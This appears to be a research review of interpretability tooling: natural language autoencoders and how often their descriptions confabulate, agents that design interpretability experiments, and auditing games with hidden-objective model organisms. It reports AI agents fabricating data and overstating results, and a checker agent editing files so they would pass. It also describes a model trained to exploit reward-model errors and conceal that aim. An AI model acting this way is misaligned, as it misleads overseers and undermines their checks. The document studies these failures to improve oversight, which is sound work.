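A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to recover an activation, but not that the description is true. Šekrst and Geld's *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* compares this to a police line-up. A witness who knows nothing about what a suspect did can still describe the suspect well enough for officers to pick out the right person.

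### Identifying an activation without explaining it

One of their example descriptions links an activation to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and adds that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may be able to estimate the activation from the words alone. In that case, the description would score about as well if the claim about bad news were removed or replaced with a false one, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class. Changing the activation could distinguish these versions, because they imply different effects on the model's behavior.

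One objection is that words about an activation's role can clearly matter. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description and used the difference to alter the model's activation, which changed the model's choices. Šekrst and Geld reply that a word is scored by where it moves the reconstruction, whether or not it describes the activation correctly. That seems right, but a false word will still lower the score if it moves the reconstruction away from the true activation. Experiments are therefore needed to measure how often false claims don't lower the score.

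Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. Suppose a rule σ swaps "cat" and "dog" wherever they occur. A new verbaliser writes σ(z) in place of the old text z, and a new reconstructor R′ undoes the swap before doing what the old one did:

R′(σ(z)) = R(σ⁻¹(σ(z))) = R(z)

Every estimate and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) stay the same, but a person reading the new text would think that passages about cats were about dogs. The proof doesn't show that training produces such pairs, and both the warm start on ordinary English and the penalty for drifting from it make them less likely.

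### Answers that don't need the activation

A verbaliser can also be right for reasons unrelated to the target model's internals. If the input text is enough to answer a question, a correct answer is weak evidence of what the target model has computed. Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, looked for this problem in six tasks that other researchers had used to evaluate verbalisers. Each task asks for a fact about something named in the input, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, they gave an ordinary language model the input text and the question, but no activation.

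| Method | Average accuracy, Llama-3.1-8B | Average accuracy, Ministral-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Patchscopes | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| LatentQA's trained verbaliser | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Text only | 0.64 | 0.68 |

Since the text-only model did at least as well on average, these tasks can't show that a verbaliser reveals anything beyond the input.

The researchers then trained another model to rebuild the input text from the target's layer-15 activations, and had an ordinary Llama answer the questions from the rebuilt text. This method was about as accurate as the trained verbaliser on most tasks. The verbaliser could therefore get similar scores by rebuilding the text, though the result doesn't prove that it works that way.

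Li and colleagues also wanted questions that couldn't be answered from the text, so they trained target models on biographies of invented people. In one version, each person's attributes fitted common associations with their name. In another, they shuffled the attributes among the people, and in a third they made up both the names and the attributes. LatentQA's verbaliser named the right country 72% of the time in the first version, 3% in the shuffled version and never in the made-up one. When the verbalisers were given activations from the model trained on shuffled facts, their answers matched the original attributes better than the shuffled ones, so they were apparently inferring the attributes from the names.

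In the reverse test, the verbaliser was trained on the made-up facts but the target model was not. An accurate verbaliser would not have reported these facts, yet LatentQA's gave the "right" answer 12–45% of the time, depending on the attribute. Some of these answers were probably correct by chance, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. Still, the result suggests that a verbaliser trained on information its target lacks may wrongly attribute that information to the target.

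Li and colleagues tested only these two methods, on models with about 8 billion parameters. Activation oracles have since recovered secret words that never appeared in the text, and natural language autoencoders (NLAs) have also passed a harder test. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing collected blog posts, extracts from old books, and essays by writers who each had one of nine native languages. They asked Qwen3-8B for the blogger's age group, the book's period or the essay writer's native language. They gave Qwen either the text or an NLA's descriptions of Qwen's activations at four to eight places in the text. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions than with the text for almost all of the 32 wordings of the question.

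This is good evidence that the NLA brought out information that Qwen had represented but couldn't report when asked. However, a more capable reader could also find this information in the text. Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen when both had only the text. To test whether a verbaliser adds anything, an auditor should therefore compare it with the strongest available model given only the text, as well as with the target model.

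### Starting from false statements

If reconstruction favoured true descriptions strongly enough, training should correct an NLA that starts out writing falsehoods. Researchers tested this with Qwen2.5-7B. For one NLA's warm start, they asked Claude to write false statements related to each text instead of its usual guesses about what the model was thinking. A second NLA had the usual warm start, and both then received the same reinforcement learning. Claude Opus 4.8 split their descriptions of 1,000 new texts into claims and rated how true each claim was of its text. The researchers called true claims "plausible" because nobody can check them against the model's computation.

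| | Usual start | False start |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The NLA with the false start eventually reconstructed almost as well as the ordinary NLA, although 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. The ordinary NLA's text became less truthful as its reconstructions improved. Denamganaï cites the comparison as evidence that reconstruction can improve without improving a reader's ability to reject false accounts.

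A few true words may account for most of the reconstruction accuracy. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. In a side experiment, an NLA that learned only from the paragraph about the last token still reached an FVE of 0.67. False statements can also improve reconstruction if they vary with the text in a way the reconstructor can learn.

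Reinforcement learning removed wording that carried no information. When the researchers added the same sentence about destroying Carthage to every warm-start description, the verbaliser stopped writing it within 100 rounds. A sentence that appears in every description can't help the reconstructor tell activations apart. False statements can still help it do so if they vary with the text.

Qwen2.5-7B is small and dated, and the researchers trained on a fifth of the documents Anthropic used for the same model. Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6 was much more accurate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues judged 64% of its claims about themes plausible, along with 28% of those about named entities and 24% of those about other details. But its FVE was 0.61, lower than that of either small NLA. The judges and target models differed, so the two sets of figures aren't strictly comparable, but they aren't evidence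 that a higher FVE indicates truer text.

Larger open models don't seem to solve the problem. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues checked the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support 93% of the claims for Qwen2.5-7B, and 76% for both Gemma-3-27B and Llama-3.3-70B. They also trained NLAs for three models themselves, and found that unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the FVE rose. Anthropic had found a roughly flat rate of confabulation in its own models, so the studies disagree about whether training makes the problem worse, but neither found that ordinary training fixes it.

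The same descriptions were still very informative. A judge model that read only a description picked the text's true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time. In one of the researchers' examples, the source said that Jonn Hart was a stage name and that the singer's real name was Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's description correctly indicated that the text was giving someone's real name, but offered three wrong names, including Kristopher Ellis. A reader could recognise the sentence from this description but would be misled about the name.

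### Changing one claim at a time

An overall score can't show which parts of a description the reconstruction depends on. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, measured this by changing one claim, leaving everything else alone, and reconstructing the activation again. The score is

r = (c − c₀) / (1 − c₀)

where c is the cosine similarity between the estimate and the true activation, and c₀ is the average similarity for mismatched pairs. A score of 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. For a description z,

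drop = r(z) − r(z with one claim changed)

Dingeto calls a claim grounded if the drop exceeds a threshold. This means only that the reconstructor relies on the claim, not that the claim is true.

On the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B, the descriptions had an average score of 0.84. But of 1,517 specific claims, only 2.1% were grounded at a threshold of 0.05, and 4.2% at a threshold of 0.02. These figures are lower bounds because the method isn't very sensitive. In a related check, it detected topics only 28% of the time when the activations did encode them. If it misses specific claims at the same rate, the true share at the 0.05 threshold would still be only about 7.5%.

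Paraphrasing whole descriptions lowered the reconstructor's score only to 0.75, but masking their content words lowered it to 0.04. The reconstructor seems to get most of its information from the general meaning of a description and little from any one detail.

Many details in the generated text may not have been in the activation. Linear probes were about a third as accurate at recovering specific facts as at recovering the general meaning. A verbaliser that has to write a specific-sounding description may fill the gaps with likely details.

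The test requires edits that change only the intended claim. One language model that Dingeto tried did this in 68% of cases. Its edits that changed too much made grounding look about seven times as common as it was, so Dingeto used another model, which got 99% of the edits right.

### Private codes

A claim can be grounded and still false. Dingeto studied this in small transformers trained on template stories, where the correct details are known exactly. One story placed Mia in a forest with a compass. Dingeto took the activation after those details but before the part where Mia juggles and finds a bead. These are the claims that the verbaliser made:

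| Claim | True? | Drop when changed |
|---|---|---|
| The character is Mia | Yes | 0.01 |
| Mia is at the market | No | 0.10 |
| Mia is carrying a mirror | No | 0.11 |
| Mia goes on to paint | No | 0.14 |
| Mia finds a shell | No | 0.00 |

The description scored 0.94, but the reconstruction depended on three false claims and hardly at all on the true one. The verbaliser and reconstructor were trained together and seem to have developed a private code, in which a word such as "market" has a meaning other than its ordinary one. The word "paint" can't be an inaccurate report of the story's activity, because the activation came before the story mentioned any activity.

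Such codes appeared in all five of Dingeto's ordinary training runs. To confirm that they were private, Dingeto trained an independent reconstructor that had never processed the pair's descriptions. For the parts of the story where codes had appeared, the share of grounded claims fell from 53–89% to 8–23%. True claims stayed grounded, so the drop wasn't simply due to the new reconstructor being worse.

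In larger released NLAs, private codes seem to be at most part of the problem. Denamganaï gave the descriptions from Qwen2.5-7B's NLA to the reconstructor from Gemma-3-12B's NLA, and vice versa. Gemma's reconstructor was no worse than Qwen's at using Qwen's descriptions to separate true accounts from false ones. Gemma's reconstructor had some advantage over Qwen's on Gemma's descriptions, but it still performed poorly.

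The main experiment asked whether a description helps a reader reject a false account. For about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote short true accounts, then produced eight rivals to each by changing one or two claims. A judge model had to pick the true account using the NLA's description. The score was the share of rivals ranked below the true account, with ties counting as half. Because the wording of the accounts could give away the answer, Denamganaï repeated the test with descriptions from the wrong conversations and calculated

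gain = (score − score with wrong descriptions) / (1 − score with wrong descriptions)

The gain is the share of the possible improvement in score achieved by replacing the wrong descriptions with the right ones. For example, a rise from 0.56 to 0.615 is a gain of 0.055/0.44, or about 12%. The judge gained about 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma, while a judge given the transcript gained 92–100%. Methods using Qwen's descriptions or activations gained 58–74% when they only had to recognise which conversation an account came from. This fits Šekrst and Geld's distinction between identifying something and describing it correctly.

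The comparison with the transcript is harsh, because each description covered a single activation near the end of a conversation, which can't hold every detail. A further test avoids this problem. Denamganaï asked whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, and established the truth by running the model without the hint. A linear probe could find this information in the activation, but the NLA's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges recovered little of the information from them. This failure is more worrying because reading the transcript doesn't settle what caused the answer.

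### A reward for more than the best single guess

Lek and colleagues attribute part of the problem to the reconstructor having to give a single estimate. Suppose an activation is equally likely to be (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, −1). The description "horizontal" is true and rules out half of the possibilities. But if the reconstructor then guesses (1, 0), its squared error is either 0 or 4, which averages 2. Without the description, the same guess has possible errors of 0, 4, 2 and 2, which also average 2. The description is true and useful but doesn't reduce the average error, so the verbaliser isn't rewarded for it.

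Their alternative, Flow-NLA, gives the reconstructor the description and a noisy copy of the activation:

x = a h + b ε, with a² + b² = 1

Here ε is random noise, and a and b set how much of the activation remains. The reconstructor predicts the noise, and the verbaliser's reward depends on the reconstructor's errors across many noise levels. In the example, a noisy copy might lie about halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1). The word "horizontal" now rules out (0, 1) and improves the estimate, so the verbaliser is rewarded for using it.

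| Target model | Unsupported claims, standard NLA | Unsupported claims, Flow-NLA | Accuracy on questions about the text, standard and Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7%, 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2%, 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5%, 78.4% |

The descriptions remained about as useful and made fewer unsupported claims, but most of their claims were still unsupported. That isn't surprising, because the new reward doesn't check any claim against the text. The researchers say they ran the two methods differently, so the new reward may not account for all of the improvement.

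### More input and a late check on facts

Bazzani and Mossing changed the verbaliser's reward and gave it activations from 28 layers instead of one, plus a weighted mixture of activations from earlier positions. It still has to reconstruct only the activation from layer 24. The extra layers helped most with information that was easier to find in early layers, such as some secret words, while the earlier positions mainly helped with dating books.

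After 500 rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning, the researchers added 50 rounds with a reward for factual accuracy. Claude Opus 4.8 compared each description with the text and with four continuations that the target model might write. It gave high scores to specific, correct claims and low scores to false ones. The extra rounds made claims about the text substantially more accurate, but they also made the NLA less sensitive to concepts that the researchers had added to the activations.

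The short duration matters because when the researchers penalised false claims throughout training, the verbaliser made fewer of them mostly by becoming vague. For example, its description of an announcement for a Korean-language event mentioned only an academic event involving language or culture. A low error rate can therefore mean that a verbaliser's descriptions are too vague to be useful.

The judge also ignored claims that it couldn't check, including claims about the model's inner state. The method therefore trains accuracy on claims that a person could already check by reading the text. It might also make claims about the model's processing more accurate, but Bazzani and Mossing didn't show this.

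Averaged over 12 runs, scores on every test rose sharply in the first 100 rounds of training. After that, the NLAs got worse at revealing a book's period and at naming a plausible method behind a mathematical answer, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the verbaliser may replace information an auditor wants with information that helps reconstruction more, such as quotations from the input. A version that received activations from 12 neighbouring positions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. Developers should therefore test several stages of training on the questions they care about, instead of choosing the stage with the highest FVE.

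### Training the target model

Dingeto's remedy is to change the target model so that chosen information is easier to extract. The method, RECAP, attaches small linear classifiers to one of its layers during training and minimises

total loss = language-modelling loss + w × classifier loss

where w sets how much the classifiers matter. For the template stories, they had to identify details such as Mia's location. New NLAs trained on the resulting models stated the chosen details correctly almost every time, and the private codes disappeared. The language-modelling loss barely changed.

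The results were weaker on Pythia-160M, a real but very small language model. Dingeto trained it to keep 64 common content words easy to detect in its activations. A new verbaliser then made claims about which of these words had appeared, and 44% were true, compared with 6% without RECAP. The verbaliser still relied on some false wording. A newly trained probe was much more reliable. It scored true claims higher than false ones with an AUC of 0.965, so it could be used to check the verbaliser's text.

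RECAP covers only the information that a developer chooses in advance, and adding it to a finished model requires more training. On Pythia, most of the benefit vanished within 250 steps of further training without the classifiers, although applying their loss at every tenth step preserved much of it. Information can also be easy to read from an activation even if the model doesn't use it. Patching the activation hardly changed behaviour, so a probe could confirm that a claim matches what the activation contains without showing that this information affects the model's output.

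### Working rules

An NLA's claims about themes deserve more trust than its claims about details. The Opus 4.6 figures support this, although more than a third of that NLA's claims about themes were still implausible. A name, number or quotation should count for very little until someone has found it in the transcript, even when the NLA has a good FVE.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims that recur across descriptions deserve more trust than claims that appear only once. If the descriptions all come from neighbouring tokens, recurring claims deserve only a little more trust.

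Before treating a verbaliser's claim as a discovery about the model, an auditor should give a strong language model the transcript and the same question. If that language model gives the same answer, the verbaliser may have added nothing. When a verbaliser doesn't mention something, that is also weak evidence that it is absent from the model's internals, since the NLA descriptions never mentioned a hint that probes could detect.

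Testing a claim about what an activation does requires an intervention. Šekrst and Geld suggest listing such claims separately from those that identify the activation, and marking them as hypotheses until tested. A quick first test is to edit the claim and see whether the reconstruction changes, as in the experiment with "rabbit" and "mouse". If it doesn't, the reconstruction's score doesn't support the claim. If it does, the researcher can steer the target model with the difference between the two reconstructions and check whether the model's behaviour changes as the claim implies.

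That test requires an observable behaviour, and there may be none for a claim such as "the model suspects a test". Šekrst and Geld propose using the error rate on checkable claims as a minimum for uncheckable ones. This is a sensible starting point, though nobody knows whether the two rates are related. For the Opus 4.6 NLA, it would mean assuming that at least 36% of even its broadest claims about the model's thinking are wrong.

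## Agents that design and run the experiments

In most of the work so far, a person designed the experiments. A research agent is a language model that does this instead. It gets tools, such as functions for patching and for displaying attention, and decides which to use, on which inputs and in what order. In a simple example from Barez and colleagues, the agent uses a probe to test whether the target model's activations reveal a person's gender. If they do, it steers the model along the probe's direction to see whether the model uses that information.

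In 2023, Sarah Schwettmann and colleagues published FIND, a benchmark of functions that stand in for parts of a network. An agent can't look inside a function, so it has to choose inputs, read the outputs and describe in words what the function does. In 2024, Tamar Rott Shaham and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, presented MAIA, an agent for image models that could create and edit images to test its ideas about a neuron. Haklay and colleagues credit MAIA with showing that an agent can choose its own experiments, whereas earlier systems only interpreted the results of experiments people had chosen. InterpAgent, a later example, tests feature descriptions on prompts it writes itself.

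### One pass through the loop

HyVE, which Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) present in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, explains circuits that somebody has already found. In one of their examples, a two-layer transformer reads a row of letters and gives, at each position, the fraction of letters so far that are "x". For c, x, a, the answers are 0, 1/2 and 1/3. The circuit has two components, an MLP in the first layer and an attention head in the second. HyVE examined the MLP as follows:

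1. It planned an observation, then wrote and ran code to record the MLP's output for each letter. The output for "x" differed from the others by about 2.65, while the others differed from each other by at most 0.07.
2. It proposed that the MLP detects whether a letter is "x".
3. It planned a test and ran it, replacing the MLP's output at an "x" with its output at another letter, and then the reverse. Both patches had nearly the full effect, at 0.97 and 0.99.
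4. It accepted the hypothesis and moved on. If the result had contradicted the hypothesis or been ambiguous, the instructions would have required HyVE to reject it and propose another.
5. After examining both components, it chose a role for each from a list of five, described each in a sentence and worked out the task of the whole circuit.

HyVE gets up to three hypotheses per component and five attempts at running code in each stage. If no hypothesis passes, it keeps the last one as a tentative explanation.

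The attention head shows how a test can miss an error. The head attends equally to every position so far, so it averages the MLP's yes-or-no signals, which gives the fraction of positions that hold an "x". One agent wrote that the head attends mainly to the "x" positions. If it did, the average would be close to 1 as soon as an "x" had appeared. One plan for testing the head was to remove it and check whether the model's fractions became less accurate, but they would do so whichever description was correct.

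### Small transformers with known answers

To score such descriptions, Khan and colleagues needed circuits whose workings they already knew. They used InterpBench, a collection of small transformers made from short computer programs. A compiler turns each program into a transformer, with each step in a known component. Further training then makes the weights look more like those of an ordinary model, while keeping the steps in place and discouraging other components from contributing. The researchers traced each component to its line of the program and recorded its role. The resulting benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 circuits and 163 components.

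They ran HyVE with four language models:

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct role, from a list of five | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Description quality, 0 to 1 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of the task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without an error | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |
| Quality of test plans, 0 to 2 | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

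The role scores are less impressive than they look. In this benchmark, two of the five roles belong only to attention heads and three only to MLPs. Labeling every head an "aggregator" and every MLP a "mapper", the most common role for each, would be right for 104 of the 163 components, or 64%. The agents didn't know how common each role was, but the best one beat this baseline by only 15 percentage points.

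Describing the task correctly doesn't require understanding the circuit either. HyVE sees five examples of inputs and outputs, and is instructed to trust them if they conflict with its findings from inside the model. Description quality is therefore the most informative of the first three scores. Two judge models rated each description as wrong, partly right or right, and the lower rating counted. Their ratings agreed well with human ratings. The best average, 0.59, is only slightly above what an agent would get if every description were partly right.

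### Why the testing stage fails

The agents mostly drew sensible hypotheses from what they observed. In a sample of 17 components, 16 of the hypotheses from each of the three proprietary models followed fully from the observations, compared with 7 of Qwen's.

GPT-5.4 wrote the best test plans, but almost half of its attempts to run code failed, often because of ordinary programming mistakes such as arrays of the wrong shape. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its plans tested less of what it had claimed. The plan scores are rough because they come from the same 17 components and the human raters agreed only moderately on the scores.

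One incomplete plan was meant to test the hypothesis that an MLP recognises spam by gathering information from earlier words. The agent planned to disturb the MLP at spam words and check that performance fell. That would show that the MLP matters, but not that it gathers information from earlier words. An MLP can't do that by itself because it works on one position at a time.

Removing the testing stage lowered the share of correct task descriptions from 83% to 69% for Gemini and from 75% to 65% for Claude, but by only 3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 1 for Qwen. Agents can therefore often describe the task correctly without testing. Khan and colleagues still insist on testing, because a correct guess isn't evidence about the mechanism.

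Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, also worked on 31 of the circuits, using the same Claude model but without HyVE's fixed stages. It described the task correctly as often as HyVE did, at 77%. But it intervened on the model being studied in only 15 of the 31 cases. In 12 it relied on observation alone, and in 4 it worked out the task from the examples without loading the model. Someone who read only the final answers couldn't have told these cases apart.

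### Adding three numbers in Llama

Khan and colleagues then tried HyVE on a circuit in Llama-3-8B that adds three numbers, as in "12+30+45=". This model wasn't built from a known program, so they worked out the roles of ten components by hand, using 99 sums that the model gets right. Five attention heads carry the numbers to the final position. Disabling the head that carries the first number cuts accuracy from 100% to 19%. The third number has one main head and two backups. Disabling any one of four other components lowers accuracy by at most one percentage point, although they look important because their outputs, converted to vocabulary scores, point towards the answer.

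Claude described eight of the ten components correctly and two partly. GPT-5.4 got six right, three partly right and one wrong. Gemini had written the best descriptions of the small circuits, but here it got only one right and seven wrong, often because it treated a signal that pointed towards the answer as a cause of the answer.

Claude's work on one of the backup heads shows the value of repeatedly proposing and testing explanations. Claude first proposed that the head was a main carrier of the third number, because most of the head's attention went there. Disabling the head had no effect, so Claude rejected this explanation and proposed that the head was a backup. It then disabled the head together with the two stronger carriers, and accuracy fell well below its level with only those two disabled. An explainer with access only to the attention pattern would probably have kept the first,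 incorrect explanation.

Ten components of one circuit are too few to rank the models, but the reversal for Gemini is a good reason not to assume that success on small artificial circuits carries over to real ones.

### Reproducing published research

Ordinary models have no known correct explanation to check against, so researchers often test an agent by checking whether it reaches the same conclusions as published work. Haklay and colleagues gave an agent based on Claude Opus 4.1 six circuits from earlier papers, with between 8 and 64 components each. The agent could convert a component's output to vocabulary scores, patch it or look at its attention, and it could write new prompts for any of these experiments. It averaged 4.5 rounds and 14 tool calls per component. GPT-5 then matched each of the agent's descriptions to one in the original paper.

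The researchers also compared the agent with their single-pass system, which can't choose its own experiments. Both came fairly close to the human explanations, and the agent did no better overall than the single-pass system. This could mean that choosing experiments adds little, but Haklay and colleagues argue, for several reasons, that the comparison is a poor test of this.

One limitation of this scoring method is that it does not measure the quality of the research. In the indirect-object task, the agent tested one of GPT-2 small's name-copying heads on sentences in which one company sends a proposal to another, and concluded that the head works for people's names but not for companies. This useful detail earned no credit because GPT-5 only had to pick the closest published description. The agent also lost no credit for adding that the specialisation "makes evolutionary sense", which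 none of its experiments had tested.

The published explanations can also be incomplete. One paper labelled a head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", but the agent's experiments didn't consistently show this. When the researchers checked 150 passages of general text, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. The label might still fit the sentences used in the original study, since a head can behave differently on other text. But an agent that reported the inconsistency would have lost marks, even though its answer was more accurate than the published explanation used to grade it.

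The agent's model may also have memorised the answer. When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the indirect-object circuit without tools, it listed the heads by layer and number and described what each group does. During its analyses, it had never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions didn't use the paper's terms. GPT-5, the judge, had also memorised parts of the circuit. Khan and colleagues left the indirect-object circuits out of their benchmark for this reason.

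A model can make a good guess even if it doesn't remember the paper. Claude said it didn't recognise a circuit for tracking which object is in which box, but it still outlined a mechanism much like the published one. Some answer keys make guessing easy. In the published circuit for the year task, one group contains all the attention heads and the other contains all the MLPs, so a system could sort the components perfectly without running an experiment.

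To find out how far the indirect-object results depended on memory, the researchers mixed noise into the evidence:

shown result = (1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

The evidence is intact when α is 0 and entirely scrambled when α is 1. Both systems did almost as well as before at moderate noise levels, but much worse once α passed 0.7. They must therefore have been using the evidence to some extent, because their scores would not have dropped if they had relied on memory alone.

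The good scores at moderate noise are harder to interpret, because Claude may have filled the gaps from memory or recognised the real pattern through the noise. For example, if α is 0.6 and the real results give the right name a probability of 0.9, that name still gets at least 0.36 in every prompt, while the shuffled probabilities fall on different tokens each time. The drop at high noise also doesn't rule out that memory helps under normal conditions, since a model might report what scrambled evidence seems to show even when it remembers the right answer.

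Haklay and colleagues' swap test avoids published answers, but it judges only how an agent groups components, not whether its descriptions are right.

### Newer models searching for features

These studies used models that others have since overtaken. In September 2026, Tan, He and colleagues tested ten newer models on a narrower task in *SAEScientist-Bench*. An agent gets a concept, such as text in Portuguese, and has to find the feature that best matches it among the 131,072 in an SAE for Gemma 2 9B. The agent writes its own test texts, and a tool reports which features they activate and how strongly. The benchmark has 20 concepts, and experts chose a reference feature for each.

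The benchmark scores the chosen feature in three ways. The rank score compares how prominent it is among all the SAE's features with how prominent the experts' feature is:

rank score = 100 × 2rₑ / (r + rₑ)

Here r is the average rank of the agent's feature on texts about the concept, and rₑ is the same average for the experts' feature. If r is 30 and rₑ is 10, the score is 50. The selectivity score measures how well the feature separates texts about the concept from other texts, including deliberately confusing ones such as English sentences about Portuguese. The steering score measures how much more amplifying the feature makes Gemma write about the concept, or in the language, than a random direction does.

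| | Overall | Rank | Selectivity | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' features | 85.6 | 100 | 98.9 | 57.8 |
| Kimi K3 | 65.8 | 74.3 | 92.9 | 30.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.4 | 75.4 | 91.9 | 29.0 |
| Grok 4.6 | 62.9 | 67.2 | 90.1 | 31.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.3 | 51.7 | 90.0 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 50.3 | 46.9 | 83.4 | 20.5 |

Tan and colleagues conclude that the agents are nearly as good as experts at finding selective features but far behind at finding ones that steer the model. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the agents' tool reported only activations, so they couldn't try steering before they chose, while some of the experts' features came from a public list of features for steering. The rank score can also be low for a good feature. GPT-5.6 Sol's feature for Portuguese separated the texts perfectly and steered slightly better than the experts' (88.8 against 85.0), but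 scored only 4 for rank because its activations were weak.

The mistakes in reading results are more worrying, because better tools wouldn't prevent them. To find a feature for Portuguese, Claude Opus 5 sensibly wrote the same sentence about a bakery in Portuguese, Spanish and English. It then chose a feature that was more active on the English version (4.5) than on the Portuguese one (3.8). GLM-5.2 looked for a feature for clinical symptoms and tested its candidate on a medical history that mentioned no symptoms. The activation was 70, which GLM-5.2 dismissed as negligible in its report.

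The same models could also be careful. For the concept "cat", Opus 5 found a feature that responded strongly to sentences about cats. It then tested "copycat killer" and "catalytic converter". The feature responded to those too, so Opus 5 rejected it, concluding that it detected the letters "cat" rather than the concept. Models that rank higher on general ability also tended to do better on this benchmark (rank correlation 0.80), so newer models will probably make fewer of these errors.

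### What a person still has to check

Running an agent is cheap, but checking the work can take hours of expert time. HyVE cost between $0.40 and $1.76 per circuit with the three proprietary models. In *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026), human experts needed 2.2 hours on average to review one interpretability project, including rerunning it. At that rate, one person would need more than a year of full-time work to review 1,000 projects.

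*You and Your Research Agent*, Goodfire's 2025 account of using such agents every day, gives reasons to check their work. When a bug or a blocked download stopped an agent from finishing, it sometimes made up data and plotted the result it expected. Agents also described weak results as meaningful and mistook impossibly good ones, such as 100% accuracy caused by a bug, for breakthroughs. Goodfire has its agents work in notebooks, which keep the code, its output and the agent's comments together in order. A reviewer can check much more from a notebook than from a report.

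It makes the test plan visible, for example. A reviewer who knows the subject can then compare the plan with the hypothesis and ask what result would have counted against it, without running a new experiment. For the head that averages "x" signals, the reviewer would see that removing the head can't establish where it attends.

Reviewers have to check an agent's report against its code. One agent that Bai and colleagues examined reported a correlation of 0.66 for a circuit, without mentioning that its code used only the first 20 examples. On the full set, the correlation was 0.72. The error happened to make the circuit look worse, but nobody could have found it from the report. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the same project, describes agents that claimed to have done ablation studies when their code showed otherwise. Reading the code isn't always enough either, because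 someone may find missing files or broken functions only by running it.

Controls can reverse a conclusion. In another project, an agent claimed to have found the circuit that a model uses for unanswerable questions, but in its own results, removing the circuit had only 0.73 times as much effect as removing random components. The trace therefore contained the evidence against the claim. If an agent never ran a control, a reader can see that from the trace, but someone still has to run the control to test the claim.

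Reviewers need to see discarded hypotheses because an agent that keeps trying will eventually get a favorable result. If a weak test passes a false hypothesis 10% of the time, the chance that at least one of three false hypotheses passes is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. Goodfire found that agents sometimes emphasized the one input in a hundred that gave a positive result, whereas a complete trace also shows the other 99. If several agents worked on the same question, the reviewer needs all of their traces, including those from agents that found nothing. The reviewer also needs to know which explanations never passed a test, such as those HyVE keeps when it runs out of tries.

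A reviewer can't tell from a trace what the agent already knew. The outputs in a notebook record what the code produced, but the comments are only the agent's account of its reasoning, and Claude never mentioned in its comments that it knew the indirect-object circuit. A reviewer can test for such knowledge by asking the same model about the circuit without tools, as Haklay and colleagues did.

Some of the checking can also be automated. Bai and colleagues built an agent that reads a project's plan, code and report, reruns the experiments and fills in a checklist. They tried it on 20 projects by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90% failed at least one check on reproducibility, though the standard was strict because a single failure in three runs counted and one of the checks was for repetitive code. The agent found 67 of the 87 problems human experts had found, and 51 that the experts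 had missed. Its agreement with the experts fell from over 80% to about 45% on average when it could read only the final report, or could read the code but not run it.

The 20 problems that only people noticed tended to concern interpretation. In one, an agent had reported a neuron's effect as if it held for a whole set of multilingual tasks, when the figure came only from translation. In early runs, the checker sometimes edited the files it was checking so that they would pass, even though its instructions forbade this, and the researchers had to restrict its access to the files.

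## Whether these tools help find hidden faults

The practical test of an inspection tool is whether an investigator finds more faults with it than without it. Researchers run this test as an auditing game. One team trains a model organism, which has a known fault, and usually also trains it not to admit the fault. Investigators who don't know what the fault is, either people or language-model agents, then examine the model with different sets of tools. The value of a tool is its uplift:

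uplift = (success rate with the tool) − (success rate without it)

The investigators without the tool need everything else, including the chance to chat with the model, because many faults show up in conversation.

### Chocolate in the omelette

Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes a game built around a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Developers train chat assistants partly with a reward model, a second model that scores answers roughly as a human judge would. The researchers made up 52 reward model errors, such as giving high scores to any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Haiku about all 52 through invented documents, then trained it to exploit 47 of them.

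Haiku also exploited the other five. Only the documents connected these five with the rest, so Haiku's exploiting them is good evidence that it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models. The researchers also trained it never to admit that aim.

Four teams with different levels of access to the model and its training data then had to explain one of the odd behaviours and list others with the same cause. Three succeeded, after finding the small part of the training data that described the reward-model errors. The team without access to the training data failed. With so few teams, the failure could also be due to that team's choices, and Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from it.

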